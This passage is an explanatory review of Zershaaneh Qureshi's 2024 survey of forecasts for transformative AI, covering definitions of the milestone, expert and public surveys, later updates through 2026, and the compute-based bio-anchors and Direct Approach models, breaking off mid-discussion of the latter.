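# "Timelines to Transformative AI: an investigation" (Zershaaneh Qureshi, Convergence Analysis, 2024)

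## What the report set out to do and what it counts as transformative AI

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that could change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who study AI risk use "timeline" to mean the time until AI of some stated level arrives. *Timelines to Transformative AI* surveys what researchers, forecasters, company heads and the public believed about the timeline to TAI in early 2024. Zershaaneh Qureshi of Convergence Analysis, a non-profit think tank, wrote it for people in AI safety and governance who have to choose what to prepare for. Qureshi published it as a very long post on 25 March 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on LessWrong, which hosts much of the debate about AI risk.

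The post has six parts. The first collects predictions in a table. The second and third cover the belief that more computing power is the main thing today's methods still need, and two quantitative models that rest on that belief. In the remaining parts, Qureshi asks what the predictions have in common, how far to trust them, and what they imply for strategy. Most of the recent median predictions (the date by which a forecaster gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving, or the middle answer in a survey) fall 10 to 40 years after 2024. Qureshi advises against relying on any one of them, but argues that early arrival has enough support to deserve serious research and significant weight in preparations.

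### Forecasts as raw material for scenarios

David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain started Convergence as a research collaboration in 2017. By its public launch, Convergence Analysis had a team of ten and was planning a scenario research program called AI Clarity, beginning with futures in which TAI arrives in less than 15 years. Qureshi's survey is one of the program's first publications.

Scenario planning means describing several possible futures and checking how a strategy performs in each, instead of planning only for the most likely one. Corin Katzke argued for it in Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a month before Qureshi's survey, mainly on the grounds that predictions about AI have a poor record. AI experts disagree so widely that few of them can be right, and their answers shift with the wording of the question. Experienced forecasters have done little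 better. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress at Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the site's predictions beat chance only narrowly, according to one analysis. Another analysis, of different questions, rated Metaculus more favourably but also found that AI questions are harder than most. When the Forecasting Research Institute had experts and proven forecasters debate AI risk for months, the two groups' views did not converge.

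Scenarios differ along what Katzke calls "strategic parameters", a term from the governance researcher Matthijs Maas for features of the world that determine which interventions make sense. Two such parameters are the time until TAI and the difficulty of making AI safe. Korinek, in an article that Katzke uses as an example, varied only the timeline and got three scenarios: business as usual, human-level general AI in about 20 years, and the same in about five. The AI company Anthropic varied only the difficulty of safety, from optimistic through intermediate to pessimistic. Combining the two parameters gives nine scenarios, which is useful because the parameters interact. Twenty years looks better than five based on the timeline alone, but if safety turns out to be easy, sooner might be better. The number of combinations grows quickly as parameters are added. Kilian and colleagues, whose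 work Katzke also describes, listed 14 parameters and arrived at more than 15 million combinations.

A long survey of forecasts was a reasonable place to start, even for a group with so little faith in them, because a planner who treats the timeline as a parameter still has to decide which values to include. Five years, for example, should be included only if somebody can make a case for it. Finding out whether such a case exists is much easier than finding the right date, and a survey of opinion can do it.

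A survey of this kind cannot easily settle how much weight the five-year column should get. Katzke concedes that when no strategy works in every scenario, planners still have to judge which scenarios are likelier. The research agenda that Convergence Analysis published in May 2024 gave a reason for attending to early arrival that depends less on likelihood. Those futures are probably among the most treacherous, since society would have the least time to adapt.

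### Capability, adoption and the rival milestones

Qureshi defines TAI, "loosely", as AI that is "capable enough to bring about a societal transformation" comparable in scale to the industrial and agricultural revolutions, or greater. The definition requires only the capability, so a company that trained such a system and never released it would have produced TAI, even though society had not changed. The change would come later, with wide adoption. "Arrival" in Qureshi's table therefore means the date the capability first exists in a laboratory.

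*Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk*, Justin Bullock and Elliot Mckernon's companion post for Convergence Analysis explaining the choice of milestone, is less strict on this point. It defines TAI as AI that "causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". The system in the locked building is not TAI under that wording. The post later separates the date of development from the date of transformation, so this is probably loose drafting rather than a disagreement. The difference still matters when checking a forecast, because the two wordings can give different dates.

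It is uncertain how long widespread use of TAI would take to follow its first development. Bullock and Mckernon suggest it may take between a few months and a couple of years, and they cite ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. That example is not enough to support their estimate, because trying a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganising a firm around one. They also allow that TAI could take the form of agents with their own goals, in which case the pace of change would depend on the agents' goals and abilities rather than on adoption.

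The better-known milestones compare a machine with a person. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or surpasses people across all cognitive domains. Human-level AI means roughly the same, though some surveys settle for 90% of economically relevant tasks. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms everyone. TAI is a claim about effects on society, and Bullock and Mckernon give four examples of how AI could have such effects without AGI of a high level:

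- AI automates a large fraction of current tasks and causes mass unemployment.
- A narrow system revolutionises energy production and ends scarcity.
- A totalitarian state uses AI to defeat its rivals and make its own rule permanent.
- Somebody uses AI to design a virus that kills nearly everyone.

Qureshi gives three reasons for preferring transformative AI (TAI) as the milestone: it is broad but well defined, it keeps attention on social effects, and it does not depend on any specific form of AI. The third is the most persuasive, because a planner who watched only for AGI would miss all four examples.

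The description of TAI as "well defined" is harder to accept. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares four existing definitions of TAI and finds all of them "somewhat ambiguous" because none specifies how large a change must be to count as radical. It proposes distinguishing several levels of societal transformation instead. Qureshi's comparison with the industrial revolution gives a sense of the intended size of the change but no way to measure it.

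Many of the forecasts in the report concern AGI, human-level AI or "high-level machine intelligence" rather than TAI by name. The last is a survey term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Qureshi still counts these forecasts as evidence, arguing that adoption of any of these technologies would transform society, so reaching one would show that TAI had arrived or was very near.

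This seems right, but the reverse doesn't follow. If AI can transform society without AGI, as Bullock and Mckernon insist, then TAI may come well before AGI, and a forecast for AGI is roughly a latest date for TAI. If forecasters are right about harder milestones, a survey that relies on those forecasts will therefore tend to put TAI too late.

### Does the AI of late 2026 already count?

In March 2024 it mattered little that the definition was vague, because few people thought any existing system was close to meeting it. By late 2026 it is an open question whether existing systems meet it, and the Remote Labor Index illustrates why.

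*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gathered 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same brief and input files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's to decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%.

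By July 2026 the record was 16.1%, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or 14.6% if the 22 projects that the evaluation never reached are counted as failures. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported the 16.1% figure from an update by the Center for AI Safety, which helped build the index. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

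These scores are not strictly comparable. The July agents worked with a second agent that inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for repairs. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50. The $150 limit is not far below what the median human charged, which matters for any definition that includes "more cheaply". Still, a better set-up is unlikely to explain a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months.

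A system that completes two in five of these projects is fairly clearly not transformative under some narrower definitions. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast is one of the two models in Qureshi's survey, had in mind a system that could do a large majority of economically valuable jobs more cheaply than people. Two in five is not a large majority, and these projects are an easier target than whole jobs in at least one respect. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and anything that required dealing with a client, which together make up most of a great many jobs, and ended up covering 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

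Tests at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, support the same conclusion. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best models scored 65% on average against the marking scheme. The following month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

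Bullock and Mckernon, however, thought that automating "a large fraction" of current tasks could be enough to transform society, and 41.3% of a varied set of freelance projects might be a large fraction. The index also isn't relevant to their examples of the dictatorship and the virus, since neither requires AI to do freelance work well.

Under Qureshi's definition, a system is TAI if its wide adoption would transform society, but the definition alone does not settle whether a given system qualifies. An upheaval on the scale of the industrial revolution would show that TAI had existed for some time, but not when it first appeared. If businesses spent years using one generation of models wherever it was profitable, and output and employment stayed close to their old trends, that would be a good reason to conclude that this generation was not TAI. But new models arrive within months, so businesses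 don't stick to one generation for that long, and observers will find it hard to tell which model caused which effects.

One can therefore confirm the arrival of TAI only late and can hardly ever rule it out, which is a problem for a forecast that gives a date. The obvious fix is to name a threshold in advance. One candidate is the share of all paid tasks, including physical and client-facing ones, that AI performs acceptably for less than a human would charge. Surveys already do something similar, with thresholds that Bullock and Mckernon put at between 80% and 100% of tasks. But this would again define TAI by comparing machines with workers, and would leave out the cases that made the term attractive.

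### Epoch's earlier review

Differing definitions were already a problem for Epoch's *Literature review of TAI timelines* (2023), which came out fourteen months before Qureshi's report. The review was more ambitious, aiming to put the forecasts on a common scale and rate them. Where a source gave only a few figures, Epoch fitted a curve through them and read off the probability of TAI by 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with the dates by which that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Staff members then weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it. Cotra's model got half the weight among the five quantitative models, and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, got 40% among the judgement-based forecasts. The weighted averages gave a median of 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgement-based forecasts.

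Qureshi did neither of these things, and refers readers who want extrapolation to Epoch. This restraint has some merit. Holden Karnofsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had put the chance of TAI by 2036 at more than 10%. Epoch left out that figure, fitted a curve to his figures for two later dates, and got a 24% chance by 2030. Epoch warned that the fit would misrepresent some of what Karnofsky believed, but in the table the number looks as reliable as the others. The trust ratings also varied, with one staff member giving Cotra's model a weight of 0.83 and another 0.42. Because Qureshi didn't require probabilities, she could also include sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who rejects early dates without offering one of his own.

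Three of the five models in Epoch's review had medians later than 2100, and Qureshi discusses none of the three. Only one, Tom Davidson's, is listed by name, under further reading. These models use base rates, such as how often economies have shifted to a much faster mode of growth, or how quickly major insights in AI have accumulated. The two models that Qureshi does examine both assume that computing power is the main driver of progress. Qureshi admits to having made no concerted effort to find models without that assumption, and adds that such models are difficult to construct, but Epoch had already collected several. Leaving them out partly explains the agreement Qureshi found, at least among quantitative models.

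## The forecasts it collected and how far they agree

Qureshi gathered predictions from AI researchers, the public, experienced forecasters, well-known individuals and two quantitative models. The oldest survey of researchers in the collection is Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), conducted in 2012 and 2013. Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2019) surveyed researchers in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Zhang and colleagues (2022) wrote to all 2,652 people who had published at two leading conferences in 2018 as part of a 2019 survey for *Forecasting AI Progress*. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran similar surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

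Both public polls are from 2023, when the Sentience Institute surveyed 1,099 Americans and Public First surveyed 2,000 UK adults. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together specialists and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions. Metaculus pools its users' predictions. Among the individual forecasters, Karnofsky and Cotra gave explicit probabilities.

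| Source | Asked in | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 99% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median human | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | Every task (HLMI) | 2060 |
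| AI Impacts | 2022 | Every occupation (FAOL) | 2164 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Every task (HLMI) | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Every occupation (FAOL) | 2116 |
| Sentience Institute, US public | 2023 | AGI | 2025 |
| Sentience Institute, US public | 2023 | Human-level AI; superintelligence | 2028 for each |
| Public First, UK public | 2023 | AGI | 2030–2039 |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AGI, as judged by Nick Bostrom | Between 2050 and 2100 |
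| XPT specialists | 2022 | AGI, as judged by Nick Bostrom | Soon after 2050 |
| Metaculus | Feb 2023 | AGI | 2041 |
| Metaculus | Feb 2024 | AGI | 2031 |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | TAI | 2060 |
| Cotra | 2022 | TAI | 2040 |
| Cotra's model | 2020 | TAI | 2052 |
| Epoch's model | 2023 | TAI | 2033 |

The 2040 date from 2012–13 and the researchers' date of 2047 from a decade later come from different groups of people, who were asked about milestones of different difficulty. Comparing them is therefore weak evidence about the trend in either direction, though Qureshi takes the earlier date in the older survey as a sign that forecasts have no steady trend. Müller and Bostrom, who ran the older survey, asked only about "most" professions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on AI Impacts' first survey, warned that less demanding definitions of this kind should produce earlier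 dates. Müller and Bostrom also drew part of their sample from two conferences on general AI, which probably attracted people who think it is coming.

### How the 2023 survey produced its date

In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. To keep the questionnaire short, they gave each person only some of the questions, and 1,714 people answered the one about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They asked respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

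Half of the respondents named the years by which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half received fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability of HLMI within each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reaches a 10% chance of HLMI in 2027 and a 50% chance in 2047.

The half who named years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, or about 2040, while the half who gave probabilities reached it after 34 years, or about 2057. The 2047 date comes from combining the two with equal weight, and Grace and colleagues do not know which way of asking is more accurate. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that fitting and averaging the curves require judgement calls.

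Qureshi calls the fall from 2060 to 2047 in a single year "dramatic" and says it is almost certainly due to recent advances such as ChatGPT. The survey's more specific questions give some reason to doubt this. Respondents in both years also estimated when AI would manage each of 32 tasks, and those dates moved only one year earlier on average, with eleven moving later. Most of the tasks were less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move, but one would expect a bigger change if researchers had concluded that AI was advancing much faster than they had thought. Some of the 13-year fall may reflect a change of mood about a distant, abstract milestone.

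The distant dates aren't very consistent either. Respondents put machines that do every task 24 years away, but machines that solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away. The contradiction is minor, because the gap is small and different people answered the two questions, but it suggests that few respondents had worked out what "every task" would include.

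### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

A much larger inconsistency appears when researchers answer about occupations instead of tasks. Grace and colleagues define full automation of labour (FAOL) as the point when it is possible to build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. Yet the 774 people who answered the FAOL question, taken as a group, gave it a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the HLMI date. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't peculiar to one sample.

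Qureshi suspects that the word "automation" misled people. It suggests machines at work in the economy, so respondents may have given the date of adoption, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. Grace and colleagues also list this possibility, along with several others:

- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted.
- Respondents may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task.
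- Before the FAOL question, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to go.

Slow adoption is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because employers would have to wait about seven decades to use machines that were already better and cheaper than their staff. Law or custom might delay automation that long in some occupations, but that is a lot to infer from one word.

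Physical work doesn't seem to be the answer either. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56), a category that involves more manual skill.

The preliminary questions seem a better explanation. They prompt respondents to look for exceptions, and one occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay FAOL. Respondents who weren't asked those questions first may read "every task" more loosely. Müller and Bostrom's result of 2040 fits this explanation, since they also asked about professions, but only about most of them.

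Qureshi gives the FAOL dates little weight. She argues mainly that HLMI would already be transformative, so if respondents regard FAOL as something stronger, their answers describe a world in which TAI has already arrived. This argument works if FAOL is a later event. But if the two definitions describe nearly the same event, researchers have given two answers to one question, and the later date came from the people who had just thought about particular jobs. A guess about the word "automation" is not enough reason to set that date aside.

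Wording can matter even more than this. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in which the same institute asked people to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given some everyday risks for comparison.

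### The tournament and the polls

The XPT had 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists. They estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would believe that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100, a wording that gives the organisers a definite yes or no to score. Qureshi reports these median answers from the final round:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 21% | 75% |
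| Experts on AI | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| General experts on existential risk | 10% | 48% | 90% |

Nobody can score the question fully before 2100, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would answer. That gives people a reason to think carefully, but it rewards knowledge of the other forecasters rather than of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute itself acknowledges that superforecasters' good record comes from questions that resolve soon. Qureshi therefore doesn't take sides, and notes that even the superforecasters expect AGI this century.

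The American poll is hard to take seriously as a forecast because its median respondent expected AGI in two years but human-level AI in five. People in the field use the two terms to mean roughly the same thing.

### How many predictions fall 10 to 40 years ahead

Qureshi writes that "the large majority" of the predictions put TAI 10 to 40 years from the time of writing, or between 2034 and 2064. Whether this is true depends on which forecasts are counted. A reasonable rule is to count forecasts from 2020 or later that give a 50% date or a median, using only the latest from each group, person or model. The milestone used for AI Impacts is HLMI, for the reason Qureshi gives, and for the American public it is human-level AI. The 50% dates for the XPT groups have to be estimated. A straight line between their answers for 2050 and 2100 gives about 2077 for the superforecasters, 2055 for the AI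 experts and 2052 for the existential risk experts.

Twelve forecasts qualify. Six fall inside the band: AI Impacts, the two groups of XPT experts, Karnofsky, Cotra and Cotra's model. Four fall before it: the American public (2028), Metaculus (2031), Epoch's model (2033) and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2023 gave roughly even odds of human-level AI within two or three years. The superforecasters' forecast falls after the band, and the British public's answer of 2030–2039 starts before it and ends inside it.

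The band contains six of the twelve forecasts, or seven if the British public's is counted as inside it. A looser rule could include people who named a date without a probability. That would add the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2029) and Nvidia's Jensen Huang (within five years), who fall before the band, and the economist Robin Hanson (more than a century), who falls after it, so six of 15 would be inside. Adding older surveys and outdated answers to the original twelve gives ten of 17, which is a majority, as Qureshi's summary says, but a small one.

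The upper limit fits the forecasts much better than the lower one, since eleven of the twelve fall before 2064. "Within 40 years" would have been accurate. By starting the band at ten years, Qureshi left out some of the best evidence for her own conclusion that early arrival deserves attention. Neither version shows that the forecasts are independent, a problem the later discussion of information cascades addresses.

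### Whom Qureshi chose to include

Convergence's team drew up a first list of sources, and Qureshi added to it as she wrote. She explained in a comment under the post that she chose individuals by starting with well-known names and checking whether each had made a recent prediction, which many had not. The sample leaned towards early dates. Qureshi suspected this was because she was new to AI safety and had first heard of the people who were most worried. She then looked for sceptics and found Hanson, who was useful because he had given a rough number.

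The individual forecasts in the final table vary widely. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI was possible in four or five years. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in five to 20 years, and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder, said 20 years or less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, considered anything from three to 16 years plausible. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, like LeCun, rejected early dates without naming a later one.

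One reader thought it odd to see Hanson next to top AI researchers, and also objected that the sample favours people whom effective altruists and the overlapping "rationalist" community already know. Members of those communities, the reader added, are far more likely than sceptics to put numbers on their views. Qureshi agreed, and replied that she had never meant every source to count equally and might say so more clearly in future work. The objection also applies to any count of medians, including the one above, because such counts leave out LeCun and Mitchell. The surveys are a better guide than the list of names to what AI researchers in general believe.

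Another reader pointed out an omission that biases the report in the opposite direction. The missing forecast came from Samotsvety, whose forecasters, many of them superforecasters, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 50% by 2041 and 63% by 2050. Qureshi had described superforecasters as generally more sceptical of early dates, but this forecast is earlier than that of the XPT's experts. She had not known about it, although the Epoch review she recommends relied on it heavily, and said she would include it later.

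### The same sources in late 2026

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving a mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. That the median was 28 years off on one question doesn't show that the HLMI date is equally wrong, especially as progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. But the question was about one of the few distant milestones in the survey concrete enough to check.

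On Metaculus, the median forecast for general AI fell by ten years between February 2023 and February 2024, to 2031. It later moved back to April 2033, according to a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026. By the middle of 2026 it was November 2030, with half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. That is almost the same date as when Qureshi wrote, but it is now about four years away instead of seven. To count as general AI, a system must pass several tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine.

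The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's AGI forecasts from April and May 2026. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

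These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. The experts put the chance of that at 80%, so their median date corresponds to a 40% chance overall, and their overall 50% date is probably in the late 2050s. Medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, but the error should be small compared with the spread of opinion. In the XPT four years earlier, AI experts gave a 46% chance by 2050 and superforecasters gave 21%. The definitions and participants differ, but experts' forecasts seem to have hardly changed, and superforecasters' forecasts now seem to be similar to theirs.

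Another question to the same panel comes closer to Qureshi's definition of TAI. Participants used the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, on which agriculture is a nine, to forecast AI's impact by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level nine or ten, and superforecasters about 32%. The same experts' answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Either they expect AI to transform society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI, which is possible, or they answered the two questions inconsistently.

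Recent checks suggest that such panels have underestimated the pace of AI progress. The median expert had predicted a score of 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. Todd, who is on the panel and had argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it less, and heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters correctly predicted, however, that large effects on GDP and employment would not appear so soon, and those effects matter more for TAI than benchmark scores do.

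Accuracy on short-range forecasts is also weak evidence of who is right on the longer question. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran an open survey on AI progress in 2025. Participants' median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. Their forecasts were about right on benchmarks and too low on companies' revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that participants who expected such AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. People can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about how soon AGI will follow. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who had publicly argued for timelines of several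 decades.

The AI Futures Project has quickly moved its forecasts earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published three months after the previous forecast, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would value above all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a larger change on 10 November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of that year. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI accounts for most of the acceleration.

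Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts most of METR's findings but not this conclusion. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from excellent AI researchers to AI that excels at everything, because it may require data from other fields that is slow to collect. METR's estimate has no bearing on that step, so it shouldn't change the mind of anyone who already expected progress to stall there.

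## The two models that turn computing power into dates

Most of the forecasts Qureshi collected are judgements, but two, 2052 and 2033, come from quantitative models. Both models depend on the scaling hypothesis, the assumption that neural networks will become arbitrarily powerful mainly through more computing power, or "compute". In the version Qureshi uses, data and algorithms also matter, but less. The usual evidence is OpenAI's series from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in which the design stayed much the same while compute and abilities grew greatly. People who reject the hypothesis think more compute will stop helping or become too expensive. They usually expect later dates, because researchers would first have to discover a different kind of AI.

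Anyone who accepts the hypothesis can forecast TAI by estimating how much compute would be enough to train it with current methods and when developers will have that much. Compute is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the largest training run by 2023 used around 10²⁵ of them. Qureshi concentrates on the first estimate, where the two models differ most obviously. The second deserves at least as much attention, because it may explain most of the gap between the models' dates.

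### Cotra's six biological anchors

Cotra treats the human brain as proof that a system with transformative abilities is possible, and asks how much compute it took to "train" one. There is no single sensible answer, so she uses six, which she calls anchors. Qureshi lists them with these figures:

| Anchor | What training TAI would have to match | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to adulthood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
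| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power that gets feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
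| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights on the six anchors add up to 90%. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), a guide to Cotra's report, explains that the other 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low. Reserving that 10% lowers the probability of TAI at every date.

Cotra gives most of the weight to the neural network anchors, which also take the most steps to calculate. She starts from the brain's processing power, which she puts at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and assumes that TAI would need about as much to run. From this she estimates how many parameters (the values adjusted in training) the network would have, which determines how many training examples it needs. The horizon is the amount of experience in each example, or roughly how long it takes to find out whether a change made the system better or worse.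 Multiplying processing power, number of examples and horizon gives the total compute needed for training. Cotra considers the horizon the largest source of uncertainty, since it could be anything from a second to about 30 years.

Qureshi's figure for the human lifetime anchor is misleading. It appears to be the raw number of operations a brain would perform by age 32, which is 10²⁴ if the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (Cotra's estimate before a final adjustment) for about 10⁹ seconds. But Cotra thought this count was far too low, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency, and Epoch AI gives her median for this anchor as about 10²⁸ FLOP. By 2022, Google had already used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its PaLM model, so Qureshi's table seems to give 5% weight to a threshold that developers had crossed without producing TAI. Epoch AI's figures for the neural network anchors are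 also 10 to 100 times higher than Qureshi's.

Cotra projects three trends to convert FLOP into dates. Algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. The price of compute halves about every two and a half years and levels off after a millionfold drop. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025, until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The model gives a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra thinks it is too optimistic about early dates, because regulation and other obstacles could intervene, and too pessimistic about late ones, because researchers will probably find other routes to TAI.

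Before the limits take effect, the three trends together multiply effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) by ten about every two and a half years. A threshold a thousand times higher therefore delays TAI by less than eight years. This helps explain the result of a test by the blogger Scott Alexander that impressed Qureshi. Alexander assumed slower growth in investment and slower algorithmic progress, put all the weight on one anchor at a time, and still got a median between 2030 and 2070 for four of the six anchors. That 40-year range is narrow given that the anchors differ by many orders of magnitude.

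### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks the whole comparison with biology is unsound. Machines use energy very differently from people, and he expects them to use compute differently too, so the brain's total is a poor guide to how much they will need. Alexander, who reviews the dispute in *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten, adds that planes don't fly by flapping their wings. The evolution anchor has a separate problem because it includes the computation that produced every other animal, which nobody needs to repeat to train an AI.

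Cotra's defenders can reply that the model already allows for such differences. If machines learn more efficiently than brains, one can enter faster algorithmic progress and get an earlier date. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply and rejected it. Qureshi takes him to mean that efficiency may not improve smoothly, because a new kind of algorithm could suddenly cut the requirement at a time nobody can predict. The reply works against the claim that machines are merely more efficient, but not against the possibility of a sudden jump. No other method that extends a trend would handle such a jump either, and Yudkowsky's objection doesn't support later dates. He expected AI sooner than the model predicts, and once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

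The model's inputs have held up less well than its premise. Epoch later estimated that algorithms for computer vision improve by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, about three or four times Cotra's rate. Changing this rate alone would make effective compute grow tenfold every year and a half. By 2022 Cotra's own median was 2040. A reader who had written a report on the brain's computation told Qureshi that Cotra's estimate was 10 to 100 times too high. Correcting for that would move the forecast a further two and a half to five years earlier at Cotra's growth rates.

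### Epoch's marble game

Epoch's Direct Approach estimates the compute needed for TAI without reference to the human brain. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) start from the principle that "indistinguishability implies competence", meaning that if nobody can tell a machine's work from an expert's, the machine must be at least as good as the expert. The reverse is false, since a program can play Go brilliantly without playing like a person. Imitating experts may therefore be an inefficient way to automate their work, so the compute it takes is an upper bound on what TAI requires. Epoch chose scientific papers as the work to imitate because automating science would be transformative.

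Qureshi explains the method with a bag of marbles made by either a person or a machine. A judge takes them out one at a time until she is 90% sure which made them. The average number she needs is the machine's k-performance. For a language model, the marbles are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If she would have to read more than a whole scientific paper to be sure, the argument goes, the model can write papers as well as a scientist.

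An ideal judge would extract all the evidence from every token. People notice much less, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the ideal judge's figure by a "human slowdown factor". Nobody had measured this factor, so they proposed an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% confident. For the forecast, Epoch instead polled its staff, whose median estimate was 53.1.

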